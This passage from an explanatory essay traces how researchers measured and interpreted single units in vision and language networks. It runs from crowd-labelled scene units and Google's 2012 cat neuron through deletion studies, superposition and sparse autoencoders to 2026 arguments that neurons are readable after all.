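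Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain why the difference grows with depth. A pixel at the centre of the receptive field can affect the unit along many paths through the network, but a pixel at the edge has very few. Take a row of pixels and three layers whose filters are each three positions wide. The theoretical field is 7 pixels, and the number of paths from each pixel to the unit is

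1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1.

The middle three pixels have 19 of the 27 paths. With more layers, the distribution of paths approaches a bell curve. In the simplified networks that Luo and colleagues analysed, the theoretical width grows in proportion to the number of layers n, while the width of the bell curve grows only with √n. Going from 4 layers to 16 roughly quadruples the theoretical width but only doubles the width of the bell curve.

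In a network for labelling street scenes, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grew during training from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. The theoretical field was 505 pixels.

The measured size of a unit's receptive field depends on how small an effect still counts. In some experiments, Luo and colleagues used a cutoff of about 4.6% of the effect at the centre. Covering small patches could also make the field seem too small if the unit responds to something large, such as a bed, because covering one corner leaves the rest visible and the activation may hardly fall. I expect the 72-pixel figure to be more accurate for units that respond to lamps than for units that respond to beds.

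Zhou and colleagues used the measured fields and each unit's feature map to cut out the part of a photograph that had activated the unit. They used these cut-outs, rather than whole photographs, to find out how the units corresponded to named things.

### Labels from crowd workers

The researchers might have seen what they hoped to see if they had named the units themselves, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to look at the 60 cut-outs that most strongly activated each unit. Workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. The set also included three images that activated the unit only very weakly, and workers could submit their answers only if they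 had marked these as misfits.

A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. In the scene network's last pooling layer, a unit labelled "legs" had a precision of 96%, one labelled "lamps" 84%, one labelled "pool table" 70% and one labelled "shrubs" 54%. Zhou and colleagues analysed only units with a precision above 75% (more than 45 of 60 images), which were about 60% of the units in each layer.

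A first-layer unit can meet this standard with the theme "blue", so meeting it doesn't make a unit an object detector. The evidence for object detectors comes from how the units were distributed across the six levels. In both networks, simple elements and colours dominated the early layers, and objects and scenes became more common in the later ones. The scene network was trained without object labels, yet it had more units for objects than the object network, which had more units for parts of objects.

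The procedure has a weakness that the planted images don't remove. The worker who chose the theme also decided which images fitted it, so a broader theme could earn a higher score. If 40 of the images show armchairs and 15 show sofas, "armchair" gives 67% and "seat" gives 92%. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this kind of crowd test as perhaps the most common way to evaluate labels for units, and it is one of the scores that failed their check for labels that are too general. (They call it recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit is active. Zhou and colleagues call the same number precision, because they treat the unit as a detector of the label.)

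Pictures of units still need a person to interpret them, so in 2017 Bau and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the scene network, automated the labelling with Network Dissection, a program that matches units with labelled pixels. In a test on units of the last convolutional layer whose crowd labels new raters had confirmed, people accepted 71% of the program's labels, compared with 91% of the crowd's.

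### Which objects have units

Zhou and colleagues counted 15 units that detected buildings, 9 that detected people and 6 that detected lamps among the 256 units in the scene network's last pooling layer. Units for the same object tended to respond to different versions of it. Each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people responded to figures of different sizes or to people doing different things. In the object network, 15 units responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, which fits ImageNet's many animal categories.

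Zhou and colleagues considered two reasons why some objects have many units and others none. One was that the network might develop units for whatever appears most often in photographs. They found a correlation of 0.54 between how often an object occurs in a labelled collection of scenes and how many units detect it.

The other possibility is that the network develops units for objects that help tell scenes apart. A bed, for example, helps identify a room much more than a wall does, because walls appear in almost every indoor photograph. Using the same collection, the researchers identified the most informative object for recognizing each scene category, then counted how many categories each object was best for. The correlation between these counts and the number of units detecting each object was 0.84.

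Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for 29% of the variation for frequency and 71% for usefulness. This supports the second explanation, though the two overlap, since an object must appear reasonably often to be useful. A few objects with many units, such as buildings, can also strongly affect correlations like these.

The other 115 units, or 45% of the layer, detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggested that the network might not have finished learning, or that it might also represent scenes by textures and parts. They did not rule out other representations alongside objects. Antonio Torralba, the senior researcher, said in MIT News' *Object recognition for free* that some of these units may detect objects badly, and that for others "we just don't know what they are doing". Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley who commented on the work,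 was most interested in visual concepts that have no name. A unit could respond consistently to such a concept, but crowd workers would have no word to label it with.

### Whether "detector" is the right word

Torralba also told MIT News that "the network is really finding these objects". The crowd scores can't establish this, since they cover only 60 images per unit and don't measure recall, which Agrawal and colleagues had required of a detector. But Zhou and colleagues also tested the units on the labelled scenes, and published these examples:

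| Object | Average precision | Overlap with the labelled area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bed | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Mountain | 47.6% | 11.3% |
| Building | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Billiard table | 42.6% | 3.2% |
| Sofa | 36.2% | 10.8% |
| Washing machine | 34.4% | 3.2% |
| Fireplace | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| Wardrobe | 12.7% | 4.2% |

The overlap is again measured as intersection over union. Zhou and colleagues considered the performance of many units very high and called it strong evidence of object detection. That is fair for beds, but most of the other examples are far from reliable. The overlaps for billiard tables and washing machines would fall below even the lenient 4% threshold that Bau and colleagues adopted in 2017.

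Gale and colleagues argued in 2020 that convolutional networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They compared several measures of selectivity, mostly on AlexNet trained on objects, and found that the measures disagreed widely about the same units. To see how this can happen, suppose a collection has 100,000 photographs, 1,000 of them of buses, and one unit responds to buses as follows.

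| Measure | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision among the top 60 | 57 of the 60 show buses | 95% |
| Difference in average activation | (6 − 1) / (6 + 1), if the average is 6 for buses and 1 for the rest | 0.71 |
| Recall with perfect precision | 20 buses rank above every other photograph | 2% |
| Maximum informedness | At the best threshold, the unit accepts 80% of buses and 10% of the rest: 0.8 − 0.1 | 0.70 |
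| Precision at that threshold | 800 buses among 10,700 accepted photographs | 7.5% |

The first measure corresponds to the crowd score. Gale and colleagues found that both the first and second measures gave misleadingly high estimates. The second can be high even if a unit misses most images in a class, because a few very strong responses raise the average. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

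They also examined units in two newer designs, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, including networks trained on scenes. They selected units that the automated method of 2017 had classified as object detectors, and again reported low hit rates and many false alarms. None of these units was nearly as selective as the most selective ones that some of the same researchers had found in recurrent networks trained to remember lists of words. A unit in those networks could respond more strongly to every word containing the letter "j" than to any word without it.

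Even a low false-alarm rate can make most detections wrong when the class is rare, as in the example of the Google network's cat unit. In Gale and colleagues' AlexNet collection, only 1,241 of 721,536 images were of monarch butterflies. If a unit found 90% of them and wrongly accepted 5% of the other images, 97% of its detections would be wrong.

Units look much better at detecting a class of object when the measure ignores how rare that class is. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Its labels included places such as runways and hangars but not airplanes, yet one unit in its last convolutional layer responded strongly to airplanes. They tested this unit on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not been trained on. With a single threshold, the unit distinguished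 the two airplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else.

That is impressive for one unit, and equivalent to an informedness of 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.71, about the same as the imaginary bus unit. But two classes out of 1,000 are only about 0.2% of the photographs, so if the unit made errors equally often in both groups, only about 1% of the photographs it accepted from the full collection would show airplanes. The unit can therefore look like a good or a poor detector, depending on whether the measure accounts for how rare the object is.

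It is therefore reasonable to call the unit a "detector" if that means its activation carries a lot of information about whether the object is present, but not if it means that one could search a large collection of images with the unit and trust the results. The network needs only the first property, because its later layers combine the unit's activation with those of hundreds of others instead of applying a threshold to it alone.

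### Removing the units

Later layers may not use a unit that detects an object, and one can test whether they do by deleting the unit. Zhou and colleagues did this in the 2018 deletion study, partly in reply to Morcos and colleagues. Morcos and colleagues had found that units selective for one class were no more important to a network's overall accuracy than other units, and had concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

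The deletion study confirmed the finding but not the conclusion drawn from it. Deleting any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. As with the bed unit, whose removal mostly affected youth hostels and bedrooms, the loss was concentrated in a few classes. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Deleting units that were more selective for a class tended to cause a larger maximum loss in any one class. These losses barely show in overall accuracy because it is an average over 365 classes, so a 50-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.14 points.

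The researchers then deleted several units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced the remaining accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five deletions and by more than 40 after ten. Deleting randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

The training method also affects how much a network relies on single units. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the fifth layer's units at each training step, deleting a single unit afterwards did much less damage. The layer also had far fewer units that matched a concept. Dropout had spread the information about each class over more units, but accuracy was about two points lower.

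In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues found that the four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They used the training photographs to choose which units to delete and measured the effect on separate test photographs, so they weren't picking units that happened to matter for the test photographs. For each class, they measured how well the network told it apart from all the others, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

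| Units deleted, out of 512 | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 others | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Deleting only the first four units lowered the accuracy for ski resorts to 64.0%. The pattern was similar for the other scenes. On average, deleting the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while deleting the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

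This is stronger evidence than the crowd labels that object units matter to the network, but it doesn't show that a unit responds to the object its label names. Deleting a unit that responded to bedspreads, or to the general look of a bedroom, would also make bedrooms harder to recognize. The results also don't suggest that each scene has its own unit. About 20 units carry most of the information about a ski resort, and other scenes share some of them, since a unit for trees is also useful for parks and forests. The same units can therefore be fairly selective for objects and form a distributed code for scenes.

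## How the expectation of one concept per unit spread and was revised

Most people learned of Google's cat unit from the press or Google's blog, neither of which reported the unit's accuracy. The story came out in the last week of June 2012, while Le and colleagues were presenting their paper in Edinburgh.

### The announcement in June 2012

On 25 June the New York Times published an article by Markoff (2012), *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*. Jeff Dean, who led the project with Andrew Ng, said that nobody had told the network during training which images showed cats. "It basically invented the concept of a cat," he said. A day later, in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) compared the network to a "newborn brain" that watches YouTube for a week. They wrote that, to their amusement, one of its artificial neurons had learned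 to respond strongly to pictures of cats.

Dean's remark goes well beyond the blog post's wording, because a unit can respond strongly to cats and also to many other things. The caption to the post's picture, which describes a neuron that "learned to detect cats", claims more than the post's wording but less than Dean's remark. The Los Angeles Times article *Google’s artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats* said that the computer would "come up with the concept of a cat on its own". Having that concept should at least include telling cats from other things more reliably than a unit with 74.8% accuracy does.

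Dean added, "We probably have other ones that are side views of cats." If he was right, the cat neuron responded to cats seen from the front, and the network represented cats across several units.

Markoff wrote that the network seemed to mirror biologists' theories that individual neurons learn to detect significant objects. He described the "grandmother neuron" but didn't mention the rival idea of a distributed code. Ng was more careful in the same article, and called the comparison between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful".

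The press accounts also changed some of the figures. Smithsonian Magazine, in *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*, repeated the Times headline's figure of 16,000 computers, although Markoff wrote in the article that there were 16,000 processors. In August, MIT Technology Review's *Self-Taught Software* (2012) reported that the system recognized 3,200 items.

| Press account | What Le and colleagues reported |
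| --- | --- |
| 16,000 computers | 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores |
| Accuracy on 20,000 kinds of object roughly doubled | Accuracy on 22,000 categories rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, a gain of 70% |
| The system could recognize 3,200 items | The network labelled 15.8% of test photographs correctly |
| The computer learned without any help from humans | Training the cat unit took no labels, but finding it did, and so did the ImageNet result |
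| The cat picture is a composite image | A search computed the picture from the network's weights, without photographs |

The figure of 3,200 probably comes from mistaking accuracy, which is a share of photographs, for a share of categories. History of Information's *A Large Scale Neural Network Connecting 16,000 Computers Appears to Emulate Activity* treats 3,200 as another way of stating the 15.8% accuracy, and 15.8% of 20,000 is 3,160. A network could reach 15.8% by classifying about one photograph in six correctly in every category, without recognizing any category reliably.

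These errors exaggerate the network's size and skill, but none implies that a network has one unit per concept. Readers more likely got that idea because everyone told the story with one neuron, one animal and one picture.

### From the cat unit to research on circuits

By 2014 the expectation was definite enough to test. Agrawal and colleagues wrote that visualizations of this kind suggested networks consist mainly of grandmother cells, but they found such filters for only a few classes. Zhou and colleagues, who studied the scene network, cited the Google result as an earlier case of a network learning to detect objects without labels for them.

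Several of the same researchers then created Network Dissection, which has this expectation built into its procedure because it gives each unit only the label that fits best. If a unit responded to both dogs' faces and arrays of dots, the program would list it under only one of them. The count of "unique detectors" is a reasonable way to compare networks, but it can't show how many units respond to more than one thing.

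In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying networks one unit and one connection at a time. They claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that the connections between features form circuits people can understand, and that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. They worked mostly on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet.

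Researchers still cite the early pictures as the start of this line of work. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that early studies found neurons "closely aligned with recognizable concepts". The first two studies they list are by Le and colleagues and by Zeiler and Fergus, followed by Network Dissection and *Feature Visualization*. This claim is stronger than what the first two studies measured. Le and colleagues reported the accuracy of the best units for three classes, and Zeiler and Fergus printed nine activations per feature map without scoring any map as a detector.

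### How much the early pictures caused

The idea that each unit represents one concept predates the pictures. Konorski proposed neurons for faces and places in 1967, and Le and colleagues named the grandmother neuron as an inspiration, so they were looking for such a unit before they had a picture of one. People accustomed to hand-designed features had a separate reason to expect meaningful units.

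Researchers at the time also did not agree that networks had one unit per concept. Girshick and colleagues thought that a few class-tuned features worked together with a distributed representation. Szegedy and colleagues argued that units were no more meaningful than random directions. Even in the scene network, 45% of the units in the last pooling layer detected no object. Taken together, these papers gave readers in 2015 little reason to expect a unit for every concept.

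The pictures made it look as though an old conjecture about brains had been observed to hold in machines. Agrawal and colleagues' remark is the best evidence for this, because they identify visualizations as the source of the impression they set out to test. Citations are weaker evidence, because an author can cite the cat unit in an introduction without having learned anything from it.

The format of the figures probably also helped spread the expectation, because a panel with one row per unit encourages readers to name each row. Szegedy and colleagues showed that rows for random directions can look just as coherent, but few papers print them.

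The early visualization methods have lasted better than the expectation of one concept per unit. In 2026 researchers still begin with top-activating examples. Tigges and colleagues also applied activation maximization to text instead of images, having AI agents write texts that activated units in a language model more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

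### Polysemantic units and superposition

The first published panels already included evidence against one concept per unit. R-CNN's 2013 display included a unit that responded to both dogs' faces and dot arrays. In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune concluded that units in every layer respond to several kinds of image. *Zoom In* made such polysemantic units famous with an example from InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

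Olah and colleagues suggested that units that respond to several unrelated things might be useful to a network rather than flaws in it. In one circuit, a unit that detected cars seemed to pass its signal to units in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. The idea is that a network has more features to represent than it has units, so it spreads each feature over several units that it also uses for other things. Tigges and colleagues trace the standard account to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022.

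A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has four units and each concept switches on a different pair of them. There are six pairs, so four units can represent six concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat's face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guitar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Waterfall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keyboard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
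| Mushroom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every unit responds to three unrelated things, so the top-activating examples for unit 1 would mix cats, cars and guitars. The next layer can still distinguish the concepts without error. A cat detector in that layer adds the activations of units 1 and 2, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. It gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for a cat, 0 for a car front, and max(0 + 0 − 1, 0) = 0 for a mushroom.

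This scheme fails when several concepts appear together. A photograph of a cat next to a mushroom switches on all four units, and the detectors for all six concepts then give 1. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if most concepts are absent from most images. A layer can then represent many more concepts than it has units, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of units. A layer of 256 units has 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 pairs.

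The example also shows why superposition would be a problem for anyone who studies single units. The choice of pairs is arbitrary, since the network could have put waterfalls on units 1 and 2 and worked equally well. A researcher who finds that cats and guitars share a unit therefore learns nothing about how the network treats either one.

### Looking for directions instead of units

If concepts lie along directions that don't coincide with units, researchers have to find those directions. By 2023 this was the main programme at Anthropic, an AI company. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small one-layer language model there, and wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". "Neuron" is most researchers' name for a unit in a language model's MLP layers, and these units are much like those of image networks.

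Their tool was the sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of a layer's activations, x, and describes it with a longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. In its basic form, training minimizes

‖x − Wf‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|.

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity, as in the Google network's training. Each column of W is a direction in the layer. People inspect the top-activating examples of each entry of f, as they once did for units. In the example with four units, a successful autoencoder would have six entries in f, one for each concept.

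In 2012, Le and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on video frames, hoping its units would be meaningful. Bricken and colleagues later trained one on the activations of an already trained network, because they had found that network's own units hard to interpret.

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders still hope that one number stands for one concept, but the number now corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space instead of a single unit. The autoencoder is a second network that only approximates the one under study, so the directions it learns may describe the approximation better than the original.

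At the time, the evidence against single neurons being interpretable looked strong. A human rater scored how well each neuron in the small model could be explained, on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. In the same year, an OpenAI project used language models to explain the neurons of other language models, and found about 1.7% of those neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure. The researcher who reports both figures started the OpenAI project and has since changed his mind about what they mean.

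### The argument that units were readable all along

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks he and his colleagues misread their main examples. He explains why in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis. Superposition would require a later unit to recover the car signal from the dog units, but he says none does. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of that kind.

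Cammarata also found that the unit that responded to cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

If he is right, the unit detects one thing, a V shape, so it still can't distinguish a cat from a car. The claim that each unit computes something people can describe is weaker than the 2012 expectation that units detect things with everyday names.

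Cammarata's main evidence from image networks concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where he and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable units. He attributes this to faults in the network's design. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding improvements that others had invented to help deep layers learn, and judged 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret.

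If networks mix unrelated concepts in one unit (superposition) because they run out of units, smaller networks should mix more of them. Cammarata trained versions of a network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that units in the small ones instead covered broader concepts. One unit would respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for different cars.

That is a sensible test, and its result is hard to reconcile with arbitrary packing. Its weakness is that whether a unit is "easy to interpret" depends on who judges it. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, people felt most confident about the network whose directions they located and described least accurately. The redesigned network also doesn't show why the old one was hard to read, because a better design might have removed superposition along with the other faults. Cammarata therefore retrained the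 original design too and followed its least readable units through training. He says they gradually grew into neighbouring concepts.

He calls this growth "recursive generalization" and illustrates it with a neuron from a language model. The neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron's top examples might call it polysemantic. Its history makes the combination understandable, but the neuron still responds to different pieces of text.

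The rest of Cammarata's evidence comes from language models, whose neurons can have negative as well as positive activations. He counts the two signs, or "poles", of each neuron separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Counting poles makes the figure more favourable than counting neurons would. If 10% of poles fail the test, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one failing pole, depending on how often both fail together. A neuron that passes on both sides may still respond to two unrelated things, one for each sign. Cammarata himself warns that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one still considers and on what one regards as a single thing. His example is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

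The 90% can't be set against OpenAI's 1.7% as a measure of progress either. The models, the tools and the standards all differ.

Other researchers were unconvinced. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

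### Testing neurons by what they do

Some of the newer evidence doesn't depend on people's interpretations of individual neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. If a few neurons are enough to trace how a model reaches an answer, there is one less reason to train a sparse autoencoder, but those neurons are useful only if one can also say what each of them does.

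Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the company Goodfire, tested both points on a single language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the tested neuron activations to zero, chosen separately for each token, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that affected the model far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, an easy contrast because a description of only the general topic would often be enough.

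They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This partly supports using top-activating examples, since it suggests that one can safely ignore a neuron's many weak responses. But it doesn't justify the short displays of 2013, because the top 3% of R-CNN's 10 million regions would be 300,000 regions, and Girshick and colleagues printed 16 of them. We also don't know whether the finding holds for image networks.

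Even among language models, it's unclear how far the result generalizes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of the same basic design, by 1.4 to 6.1 times.

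Anyone explaining one prediction has to deal with the number of neurons rather than the share. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a clear meaning, there would be far too many for a person to read. The measurement doesn't show whether the meanings are clear, and inneratom-ai planned to study Cammarata's 90% separately.

In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published work from a fellowship at Anthropic that approaches neurons from the other side. The pictures of 2012 to 2014 all show what excites a unit. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output. In a language model, each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, w, and contributes its activation a multiplied by that list:

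contribution = a × w.

The neuron pushes the model in the direction of w if a is positive and in the opposite direction if a is negative, whatever makes it fire. Inputs that have nothing in common can therefore have the same effect. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to answer "John", because the program is called John the Ripper, although the neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs.

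By this standard, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. The test only counts concepts contributed at the same time, so a neuron can pass it and still represent one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Shone and Dunlap's evidence also comes only from language models, so it doesn't show whether the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 has a single effect on the layers above it.

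They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to that fact. Bau and colleagues' scene network similarly relied on units for snow, mountains, houses and trees to recognize ski resorts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap then used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In 2014, Agrawal and colleagues had found a similar gap between single filters and full classifiers.
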